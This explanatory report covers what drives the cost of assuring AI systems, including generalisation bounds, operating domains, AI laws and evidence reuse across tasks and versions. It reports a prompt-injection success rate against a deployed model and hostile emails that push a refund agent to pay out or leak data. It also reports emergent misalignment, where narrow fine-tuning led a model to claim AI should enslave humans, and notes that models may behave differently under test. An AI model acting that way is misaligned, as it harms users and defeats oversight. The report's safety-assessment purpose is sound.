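A network with more freedom to fit the data needs more data to show that it hasn't just memorised it. For a network with a million parameters, it is convenient to assume a VC dimension of a million, though this is probably too low for a deep ReLU network. Under that assumption, the VC generalisation bound requires about 124 billion training examples to keep the gap between training error and expected error on new data below one percentage point. Labelling them at a minute each would take over two billion hours.

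This requirement is unrealistic, since developers successfully train networks of this size on far less data. The bound must hold for every possible distribution of data and every network of that design, so it is usually much too loose for the network they actually get. EASA, citing a 2020 report it wrote with the Swiss company Daedalean, says the bound's values for large models are often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data.

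A developer can avoid the problem by using a fresh test set. The network is already fixed when the test begins, so its freedom to fit the training data no longer matters. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives the number of independent test examples as

n = ln(2/δ) / (2 × gap²)

n is about 38,000 for a gap of one percentage point and a one in 1,000 chance of a larger gap. For a gap of 1.2 points, the same formula gives the 26,393 images that Pai calculated for the taxiway sign detector. EASA accepts bounds of this kind but points out that the developer needs a large test set in addition to the training set.

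### Bounds for compressed networks

Another approach counts the bits needed to describe a network instead of its parameters. Many trained networks contain a lot of redundancy, so a developer can compress them with little loss of accuracy. There are at most 2^K networks that fit into K bits, and the fewer there are to choose from, the less likely it is that one of them fits the training data by luck. A simple version of the bound is

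gap < √[(K × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The table compares the methods for a million-parameter network, with a gap of one percentage point and a δ of one in 1,000. The compressed size of 100,000 bits is an invented example.

| Method | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| VC bound, VC dimension of 1 million | 124 billion for training |
| Bit count, 32 bits per parameter | 111 billion for training |
| Bit count, compressed to 100,000 bits | 347 million for training |
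| Fresh test set | 38,000 for testing |

Compression reduces the requirement by a factor of 320, but it is still far above what a test set needs. The guarantee applies to the compressed network, so the developer has to use that version.

For language models, newer bounds of this type can even tighten as models grow. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025) studies models whose training data grow in proportion to their parameters. A model with a billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each and trained on 20 billion tokens, has 0.2 bits of model per token. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as many tokens, has the same ratio, so the extra parameters don't loosen the bound.

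Two other terms in the bound by Finzi and colleagues shrink as models grow. The model's loss (its penalty for poor predictions) varies less from token to token, and storing the parameters with fewer bits worsens its predictions less. Larger models should therefore have a smaller gap. This is strong evidence against predicting how much data a guarantee requires from parameter count alone. However, the larger model gets its tighter bound with ten times the data, and the bound covers only how well it predicts text like its training text, which a model could do very well while still giving dangerous advice.

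None of these bounds can replace the completeness check, because they all apply to an average. If pictures came equally often from all 7,776 cells and the runway detector failed on every picture from one cell, its overall error rate would rise by only 0.013 percentage points, which could easily go unnoticed within a bound of one percentage point.

### Conditions that nobody listed

The grid checks only the factors that someone put in the ODD. The runway detector could have 300 pictures in every cell, all taken by one type of camera with a clean lens, and still pass the check. EASA tells developers to look for errors from using a single source or different cameras, but it can't list every such factor. It says, for example, that it is impossible to codify all the possible backgrounds in pictures.

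Developers can also look for gaps without using named factors, for example by projecting the data onto a two-dimensional plot and finding empty areas. EASA and Daedalean also suggest a program that estimates how likely it is that a data set comes from the intended distribution. This program is fairly easy to check because developers can test it on unlabelled data. These tools can find parts of the ODD with few examples, or differences between the training and test sets, but they can't reliably reveal a condition that is missing from all of the data. Based on MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning, EASA concluded that judging completeness requires several methods and, in most cases, extensive work by experts. Finding the right factors is separate work from filling the cells, and the number of samples doesn't measure it.

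Experts struggle to define an operational design domain (ODD) even when they know the system well. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) says that the links between factors can be almost impossible to define beforehand, for example when they depend on the weather. It proposes deriving the ODD from recorded data. Any set of conditions close enough to the recorded ones counts as inside the ODD, and developers can supply examples that must stay outside it.

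Drawing the operational design domain (ODD) around the data could capture combinations of conditions that experts would have missed, and could help warn a crew when a flight leaves the range the data covers. It is less useful for checking completeness, because the data will always appear to cover an ODD derived from it. If nobody recorded a landing in fog, comparing the two can't show that fog is missing. Checking completeness still requires an independent description of the intended use.

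Nobody has written such a description for a language model trained on text from across the web. There are no agreed factors to divide into bins and no target for how often each kind of text should appear. Someone could count the documents about aviation or remove duplicates, but couldn't tell whether the collection was complete. Issue 2 doesn't yet cover large language models, and AVweb reports that they were still a research topic at EASA's conference in September 2026.

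EASA's rules for ready-made models suggest how an aviation company might try to use one anyway. The company would define an ODD for its own application and build a test set to match. It would rely on the supplier's documents about the training, and if those were inadequate, it would have to meet many of the training objectives itself. Much of the new work would then depend on the amount of test data, not training data. EASA would also expect the company to identify the functions it doesn't use and prepare to switch them off, but nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose language model can do.

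## General-purpose models with no fixed operating domain

A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model can write an operational design domain (ODD) for that product, but the model's developer usually can't write one for the model itself. Hospitals, shops and software firms all use the model, and many of them decide how to use it only after its release. Deployment scope (the places, conditions, users, tools and permissions with which a system is used) therefore differs for each customer, and the developer has to decide what to assure before it knows most of these scopes.

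### Khlaaf's case for defining the domain first

Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written at the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without a defined operating domain. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety means preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings. A model that does exactly what its developer intended can still cause harm, so showing that it meets those intentions isn't enough.
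2. Risk combines the likelihood of a hazard with the severity of the harm, and both depend on how people use the system.
3. A model with no defined domain has so many applications, and therefore so many risks, that assessing them all is "intractable".
4. Assessors should therefore carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

Khlaaf compares assessing general-purpose models with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. She thinks it would be unproductive to assume that assessors must first evaluate a general-purpose model on every conceivable task.

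Her version of an ODD for AI has five categories: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the organisation's assets. The category for people distinguishes nine roles for a "human in the loop". A doctor in the loop who corrects a model's errors makes the system safer, but one who is there only to take responsibility does not.

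Assessing each use separately implies that the cost rises with the number of uses, though Khlaaf doesn't present this as a cost model. Her sample list has 17 application areas and 19 protected characteristics. Checking every area for every characteristic would take 323 checks, before considering tools or users.

She also points out that software failures come from design flaws, unlike the random failures of worn hardware. This is another reason to assess each use separately, because a model's failure rate depends on where it is used. If a model always leaves handwritten dose changes out of its summaries, the fault will spoil 5% of summaries in a hospital where one letter in 20 contains such a change, but none in a hospital with only typed records.

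But defining the domain doesn't supply the failure rate. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to other research, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what. In her example of a biased language model, the likelihood is between one in 1,000 and one in ten. By the trial-count formula, it takes about 30 failure-free trials to show that the rate is below one in ten, and 3,000 to show that it is below one in 1,000.

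The number of uses, like the number of tasks or hazards, depends on who counts them. "Human Health" is one entry on Khlaaf's list, but it covers both appointment reminders and drug doses. In later comments to the NTIA, a US government agency, Trail of Bits suggested assessing something more definite, namely the claims a developer has already specified and the part each subsystem plays in making the system trustworthy. An assessor can test the claim "This system never changes a prescription" without deciding how many uses healthcare has.

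### Assessing the model before anyone builds on it

Frontier developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute do much of their testing on the model itself. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this "upstream" safety and contrast it with the "downstream" safety of a finished system in its context. They describe developers' frameworks as of late 2024. For example, Google DeepMind's framework at that time set capability thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

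This approach makes sense for harms that don't depend on any customer's product. Anyone who stole a model's parameters could use it without the developer's safeguards, so protecting them is one job, however many customers the model has. Malicious users also ignore intended uses. A company might deploy a model only to suggest recipes, but an ODD that mentions only cooking won't stop a user from getting help with a weapon if the model can provide it.

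Regulators of particular industries can't easily do this work either. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a model that plans ships' voyages. Maritime authorities would be responsible for its safety at sea, but they have neither the legal powers nor the capacity to examine risks outside shipping.

Assessing the model once can also save money. For example, a hypothetical evaluation that costs $2 million and spares each customer $20,000 of testing would break even at 100 customers. The customers don't need to have anything in common except the model.

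Aviation offers a precedent for this too, because regulators certify engines separately from aircraft. An engine maker shows once that its engine works within stated limits, and each aircraft maker then shows that the engine is safe as installed. The second step is necessary because, as McDermid and colleagues note, fragments from a bursting engine can cut fuel, hydraulic and power lines. Whether they do depends partly on where the aircraft maker put the lines.

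Assuring a component without knowing its context can be hard, even when the component is simple. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 allows it, and one of the three researchers advised on such a case, an electric motor for cars. A car might have a motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Analysing all the possible layouts was more complex than analysing one actual car. A language model can be deployed in far more ways than a motor, so its developer can keep the work manageable only by limiting its claims, for example to what the model can't do with any tools its customers are likely to have.

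METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published an example framework for this model-level work (METR, 2025). It covers identifying and analysing risks, deciding which are acceptable, protecting the model, setting standards for evaluations, and monitoring after release. Its section on models that are at least as safe as others could reduce repeated work.

Even an assessment of the model alone has to make assumptions about how the model will be used. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to general-purpose models and not to the systems built from them. Its signatories still recognise that they should consider, as far as they can foresee, those systems' architecture, the other software in them and the computing power available when the model runs.

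### One model in a hospital and an online shop

McDermid and colleagues illustrate downstream safety with a humanoid robot. In a care home it has to limit its force when it touches frail residents, whereas in a factory the main protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. The safety measures a language model needs also depend on where it is used.

Suppose a hospital and an online shop both build on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The hospital's system summarises patients' notes, and a doctor checks each summary. The shop's system answers customers' emails and can refund up to $200 without human approval.

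| Evidence | Hospital | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of the model | From OpenAI | The same |
| Security of the stored parameters | From OpenAI | The same |
| Accuracy | Summaries keep every allergy and dose | Refunds follow the shop's policy |
| Tools and permissions | Can read one patient's notes | Can read orders, send emails and pay refunds |
| Users | Staff, with little text from outsiders | Anyone with an email address |
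| Safeguards | Blocks access to other patients' records | Caps each refund and the number per customer |
| Oversight | A doctor checks every summary | Staff check a sample of refunds afterwards |

Only the evidence in the first two rows carries over unchanged. OpenAI can supply useful results for some of the other rows, but the hospital and the shop have to work out what those results mean for them.

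About one in 480 of OpenAI's automated prompt injections succeeded against Astra. If a shop's agent received 1,000 hostile emails a month and the same rate applied, about two would succeed, and the shop would lose at most $400. If the agent could also export the customer database, a single success could expose every customer. The model and the attacks' success rate would be the same, but the shop would need much stronger evidence. It would also have to test its own system, because OpenAI's attacks weren't designed for it.

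Internet access changes the scope in the same way. The UK's AI Security Institute carried out test runs with internet access in July 2026, and the results apply to a different scope from results in a sealed environment.

Human oversight can reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the hospital will accept a missing allergy that gets past the doctor in at most one summary in 5,000. Testing the model and doctors together would take 15,000 failure-free summaries. The hospital could instead test them separately:

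- 1,500 summaries with no missing allergy support a rate below one in 500 for the model.
- 30 planted omissions, all caught, support a rate below one in ten for the doctors' misses.

Together these rates give one in 5,000, using about a tenth of the trials. The calculation assumes that doctors catch the model's real omissions as often as planted ones, which may be false if the model tends to leave out details that are easy to overlook. If the hospital later stops the doctors' checks, it needs the full 15,000 summaries to support the same claim, even though the model hasn't changed.

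McDermid and colleagues propose a modular safety case that separates these kinds of evidence. One module covers the general-purpose model, another covers the model as adapted to a purpose, and a third covers the whole system, including monitoring and human oversight. A fourth covers trade-offs between safety and other principles, such as fairness and privacy. The hospital and the shop could share the first module and each write their own versions of the other three.

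### What makes a model subject to the law

Lawmakers have not settled on one driver. Under the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 51*), a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Annex XIII lists the criteria for the Commission's decisions, including parameters, data, compute, input and output types, tasks and users.

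In *Recital 111*, which gives the reasoning behind the rule, the European Commission treats compute as one approximation of capability and expects the threshold to change with the technology. It also names autonomy and access to tools as criteria, and says in its guidance on AI agents that these can be decisive in designating a model. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed a way to measure a model's "reach", because a biased model can do more damage when many people use it, even if it is much less capable than the most advanced models.

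California and New York use narrower tests. The table compares the EU's rule with California's law, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), and the amended bill in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Revenue that triggers heavier duties | Not part of Article 51 | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
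| Official can designate a model below the compute threshold | Yes | No | No |

The two states differ mainly in their reporting deadlines and fees. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, although both states allow only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York also charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

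New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million in total. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law defines one by revenue instead. A company can therefore become a large developer because its sales rose, even if its model hasn't changed.

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the EU's threshold but not the American ones. A model with half the parameters trained on twice the text would take the same number of operations. So although parameter count affects whether a model crosses these thresholds, two models of very different sizes can have the same legal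 status.

### Why a trigger doesn't measure the work

A trigger determines whether a developer has duties, but it need not predict how much work those duties take, as a cost driver must. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These factors don't include whether the test predicts the work involved.

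California's law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and review it every year. The developer must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model and, by default, send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models every three months. A developer with two releases a year must therefore complete one review, two reports and four summaries, whether each model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train or ten times as many.

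How much work those documents take depends on what the developer has to assess. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers three kinds of conduct: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the control of the developer or user. Companies gather much of their evidence threat by threat, so the number and difficulty of the threats probably predict the work better than compute does. The legislature calls for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Compute may still matter indirectly, insofar as it makes models more capable.

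A compute threshold can also lead to very different amounts of work for similar models. A large enough company takes on all of these duties once a model passes 10^26 operations, but none of them apply just below that. A budget based on the threshold would therefore jump from nothing to the full amount, even though the two models might need almost the same tests.

### Where the two kinds of assurance overlap or leave gaps

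In the simplest case, the costs add up:

total cost = model assurance + assurance of each system built on it

This works only if developers pass on their findings in a form that customers can use. McDermid and colleagues suggest lists of general ways a model can fail, such as performing poorly in conditions that differ from its training. A company moving a self-driving car from France to Germany would then ask whether the road signs differ enough to cause an unsafe manoeuvre. Identifying specific hazards from such general weaknesses is still a research problem.

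OpenAI and the shop would both test for prompt injections, but the shop's tests would still be useful because they include its own tools. A second safeguard may add less protection than it seems to. If the shop used another copy of Astra to approve refunds, and every email that fooled the first copy also fooled the second, one hostile email in 480 would still succeed. McDermid and colleagues warn of such shared failures among models that have the same training data or base model.

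The same problem can affect many customers at once. If 1,000 hospitals use one model and an update makes it omit allergies, they could all start getting faulty summaries on the same day. Each hospital's safety case considers only its own patients, and the error isn't one of California's three kinds of catastrophic conduct, however many patients it harms. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators examine failures that cross industries, such as the booking systems for every form of transport failing at once.

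The laws also leave out many of the companies that decide on tools and permissions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, firms that only use or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers. The hospital and the shop would have no duties under that law, although others might apply. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version no longer covers models trained to imitate larger ones, so a small copy could acquire a dangerous ability without meeting the threshold. The EU has separate duties for high-risk systems, including agents, but has postponed them until at least December 2027. The shop's refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

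Voluntary assessments may not fill these gaps. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reports that few evaluation resources cover both what an AI system does and how an organisation designs, develops and deploys it.

The transparency reports that California requires could help to connect the two kinds of assurance. They must state a model's languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, which is close to a basic ODD. If a developer wrote "summarising medical notes in English, with a clinician checking each summary", the hospital could compare this with its own plans and ask for the evidence behind it. The law doesn't seem to require that much detail, and if a developer wrote "general assistance", the hospital would have to work out which evidence applied.

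## How far evidence carries over to new tasks, places and versions

Evidence transfer is the extent to which evidence from one task, place or model version counts for another. A hospital faces this question when it has to work out which of a developer's evidence applies to its own summaries. People who favour different cost drivers first disagree here. Those who hope to understand a network once, from the inside, expect most of that work to cover later uses too, while those who count tasks or operating conditions expect each new one to need its own evidence.

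### Three ways the cost can grow

Let F be the cost of assuring the first use and k the number of uses. The reuse fraction, r, is the share of a full assessment that existing evidence can replace. Then

cost = F × [1 + (k − 1) × (1 − r)]

This gives two extreme cases, and interactions between uses add a third:

- **Full transfer (r = 1):** cost = F
- **No transfer (r = 0):** cost = k × F
- **No transfer, with interactions:** cost = k × F + c × k(k − 1)/2, where c is the cost of checking one pair of uses

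Interactions between uses matter because two uses that are safe separately can be unsafe together. An assistant that reads patients' notes may pass its tests, and so may one that sends emails, but an assistant that does both could email the notes to a stranger.

The table assumes that the first task costs $100,000 to assure and each pair costs $10,000 to check.

| Case | 10 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
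| Full transfer | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Partial transfer, r = 0.8 | $280,000 | $2.1 million |
| No transfer | $1 million | $10 million |
| No transfer, with interactions | $1.45 million | $59.5 million |

With 100 tasks, the highest estimate is almost 600 times the lowest, so an error in r can matter far more than an error in the cost of one test.

### Common factors in benchmark scores

The best evidence for transfer between tasks comes from factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found that one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in models' scores across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten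 benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) put it at 90% for 19 models on five. If a single number really described a model, a tester could measure it with a few cheap tests and predict the model's scores on the others.

The predictions would be rough, though. A factor that explains 65.6% of the variation leaves 34.4% unexplained, so the typical error is √0.344, or 59%, of what it would be without the factor. If models' scores on a new task typically differ from the average by 10 points, the prediction will typically be off by about 6. That may be accurate enough to choose between models, but not to show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses.

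The choice of models may also exaggerate the factor. Large new models beat small old ones at almost everything, so testing both together makes scores correlate, much as shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children of different ages. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews a three-factor analysis in which the largest factor, comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. Among models of similar age and size, one score might predict another much less well.

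Some abilities also seem nearly separate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a test of hard general knowledge, although some of its correlations rest on as few as five models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single general factor but finds links between particular tests that the factor doesn't explain. For example, after allowing for the factor, models that did better on a common-sense test tended to do worse on a test of truthfulness.

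### Emergent misalignment

These benchmarks mostly measure ability, but a safety case also needs evidence about what a model is inclined to do. In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that a narrow change in training can alter a model's inclinations across unrelated tasks. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's finished GPT-4o model on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each, the assistant answered a coding request with code that contained a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw.

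The team then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost none. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It disappeared when the training examples instead showed users asking for insecure code for a security class.

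A tester who had collected 3,000 harmless answers to such questions before the fine-tuning would have had evidence for a failure rate below one in 1,000. After the fine-tuning, the rate would have been about 200 times that limit. The tester could not have predicted this from the code in the training examples alone, because similar code had no such effect when users had a legitimate reason to ask for it.

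The experiment shows that evidence about one task doesn't always hold after developers fine-tune a model only on another. The 20% figure doesn't estimate the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, because the experiment used deliberately bad training data and a selected set of questions.

Evidence recorded before a model is fine-tuned may still help testers decide which tests to repeat afterwards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment that follows narrow fine-tuning as broad but uneven across questions. They found that a model's internal activations on a question, recorded before the fine-tuning, could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. If this worked reliably, testers could start with the questions most at risk. The study describes some of its signals as only potential, so it would be premature to skip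 the other questions.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Researchers including Lorenzo Strigini, Bev Littlewood and Xingyu Zhao have tried to calculate how much an earlier record should count when operating conditions change. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini write in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (2022) that repeating substantial road testing for each new version or use of a driverless car "seems unaffordable". Engineers have long used the records of older mechanical systems to assess new ones, but Littlewood, Salako and colleagues point out in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that software makes this harder.

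Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors could defend one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable conclusion among all those that fit this belief.

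Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this to a driverless car that moves from winter to summer in the same city. They count scenarios, which are short sequences of traffic events, and want to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. They assume that:

- for each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000
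- the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter
- the car itself doesn't change, and it completes every observed scenario without failing

The second assumption is based partly on difficult scenarios making up 14% of winter driving but only 9% of summer driving.

Using summer evidence alone, the most pessimistic prior gives an 80% chance that the failure rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just above one in 1,000. A car with the lower rate would get through 200 scenarios without failing 98.0% of the time, and a car with the higher rate 81.9% of the time. After 200 successes, the confidence is therefore

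(0.8 × 0.980) / (0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.819) = 82.7%

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones. If each season needed 1,000 scenarios, r would be 0.12.

Some of their other figures seem too high. They report 84.4% confidence from 200 summer scenarios and about 89.9% after adding 1,000 winter ones. Solving the problem with their stated assumptions gives 82.7% and 84.7%. On the corrected figures, the first 500 winter scenarios are equivalent to only about 40 summer ones, and all 1,000 to about 160, so the reuse fraction is still small.

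With 200 summer scenarios, winter driving can't raise confidence above about 86%, however long it continues, because the assessor allows a 10% chance that summer is worse. In the most pessimistic version of that case, the car never fails in winter but fails too often in summer, so safe winter driving is no evidence against it.

The result depends heavily on that 10%. If the assessor were 99% confident that summer is no worse, the same 1,000 winter scenarios would be worth about 890 summer ones. If each place needs 1,000 scenarios, assuring ten places would then take about twice as many scenarios as assuring one, compared with 8.6 times as many at 90% confidence. A company might save more by studying how two places differ than by collecting more miles in the first.

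Reaching 99% would be difficult, because there could be fewer difficult scenarios overall but still a new problem, such as more cyclists. The assumption also doesn't suit a move to harder conditions, such as Waymo's expansion from warm cities into snow.

Reuse also requires detailed records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) imagine a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that records only the total of four failures, and not their types, would also be consistent with four missed dangers, twice the true number. They show that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively. A company that hopes to reuse its evidence must pay for detailed logs before it knows what will change.

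### What retraining does to old results

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. For conventional software, engineers limit retesting through change-impact analysis. They trace a change through the requirements and code to find what it could affect, then repeat the relevant tests. If a change could affect 50 of 1,000 equally expensive tests, the other 950 don't need repeating, and r is 0.95.

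Engineers can't do this for a retrained network. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, explains why with the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which applies to a model's inputs, training data and training settings. The paper also points out that compilers and other standard tools can trace dependencies in code, while similar tools for data are much rarer.

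Retraining a model to improve one task can make it worse at another, even when the examples for the other task stay the same. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its answer is w times the input. The examples for task A fit best when w is 2, and those for task B when w is 4. With equal numbers of each, training that minimises the squared error gives w = 3. If the developer doubles the number of examples for task B, w becomes (2 + 4 + 4)/3, or 3.33. For an input of 1, the error on task B falls from 1 to 0.67, but the error on task A rises from 1 to 1.33.

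A real network has far more parameters and can keep some tasks separate, so many answers may stay the same after retraining, but nobody can list beforehand which ones will. Sculley and colleagues suggest using separate models for separate problems where possible. This doesn't always help when a system combines the models' answers, because improving one model can make the whole system worse if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the other models.

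Developers can often reuse tests even when the old results no longer apply. If preparing a set of tests costs $80,000 and running it costs $20,000, a developer who reruns everything after an update saves $80,000 of the original $100,000, a reuse fraction of 0.8. The saving is smaller when experts have to search for new weaknesses by hand, or when developers have used the test set to improve the model.

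### The cost of frequent releases

Recurring cost = cost per release × number of releases

If reuse cuts the cost of assuring an update from $100,000 to $20,000, eight updates a year cost $160,000 instead of $800,000. A developer that releases more often needs a higher reuse fraction to keep its annual cost the same.

The costs of covering more tasks and more releases also multiply. Assuring ten tasks for eight releases costs $8 million if nothing carries over. If r is 0.8 for both tasks and releases, the first release costs $280,000 and each of the other seven costs $56,000, for a total of $672,000. A customer can avoid some of this cost by staying on an old version of a model, but Sculley and colleagues warn that frozen versions can become outdated and that maintaining several at once takes extra work.

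### "Similarly safe" models under the EU Code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) allows some reuse. Its signatories must assess systemic risks fully before releasing a model, but they needn't repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. They can also treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk if:

- they foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise
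- the model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk
- they know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk

The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published. The developer must also know enough about the model and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

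A developer that meets these conditions can skip independent external evaluations for that risk. This could save a lot of time, because under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Every signatory must consider four risks: weapons such as biological ones, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. At 20 days each, evaluating all four one after another would take external evaluators 80 business days. If the model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the report update that the Code otherwise requires every six months for its most capable models.

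This, like Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, seldom helps with a new flagship model. The saving may also be temporary, because if the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The benchmark condition might not catch emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned on insecure code could score no higher than the original on tests of ability and still be much more harmful. The third condition covers changes in a model's inclinations, but only if the developer knows about them. Finding them may require the tests the developer hoped to avoid.

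### Measuring the reuse fraction

Developers could settle much of this disagreement by measuring what share of old evidence still predicts failures after a change. They would record predictions from the old results, make one change, then rerun all the old tests and some new ones.

Counting how many test results stay the same would be misleading. Suppose a model fails 100 of 10,000 tests before an update and 100 afterwards, and 80 of the failures are the same. Only 40 results have changed, so 99.6% agree, but the old results predict only 80% of the failures after the update. Even then, r isn't necessarily 0.8, because finding the other 20 failures may mean rerunning all 9,900 tests that the model used to pass.

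The developer would have to repeat this for several kinds of change, since the results could be very different for a new city, a new tool and a retrained model. The new tests should include combinations of tasks, because the old ones can't reveal a failure that occurs only when the model does two tasks together. Testers would also need to check some results in real use, in case the model behaves differently under test.

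If earlier results kept predicting nearly all the failures as a developer added tasks, the total cost of assurance would rise little with scope. If they predicted almost none, it would rise roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. It could rise even faster if many failures appeared only when tasks were combined.

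## Whether capability raises the cost more than size does

Newer frontier models tend to be both larger and more capable than older ones, and developers do more safety work on them. Either difference could explain the extra work. Size accounts for only about half of the variation in the largest factor behind benchmark scores (the correlation mentioned earlier is 0.70, and 0.70² = 0.49). If capability drives the work and size is only correlated with it, a budget based on parameter count will be too low for a small model that is unusually capable.

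The obvious test is to compare the assurance effort for models of the same size but different capability. Most frontier developers don't disclose parameter counts and rarely say how many hours they spend on assurance, so outsiders have to rely on indirect comparisons.

Size directly affects the price of each test, as the two OPT models on HELM showed, but not the number of tests. Developers can also change a model's capability without changing its size, by training it further or letting it work for longer. Both methods have made models harder to assess.

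### Longer tasks

METR expresses an agent's capability as a 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert takes to do tasks that the agent should complete about half the time. In January, METR (2026) put the horizon at under four minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, before a later correction. Testers can measure a horizon only with tasks that the model sometimes fails, so they need longer tasks for a better model.

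In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its estimate of the model's time horizon was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder. Shortly before adding the model, METR had expanded the suite from 170 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

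Other test suites have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which tests models that answer without writing out their reasoning, reports that Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on four.

Long tasks are expensive to prepare because METR pays professionals to attempt them and records their times. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the researchers behind METR's 2025 paper said METR had already spent over $150,000 on these human baselines. Even so, METR has measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates the rest. The contributor points out one odd estimate in METR's data, which gave 18 hours for the easy version of a task and 10 for the hard version.

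Suppose a tester wants human baselines for 30 new tasks, with three successful attempts at each, and pays $100 an hour. If each task takes an hour, the baselines cost $9,000. If each takes 40 hours, they cost $360,000, even if no attempt fails. The tester can spread this cost over many models until the tasks become too easy.

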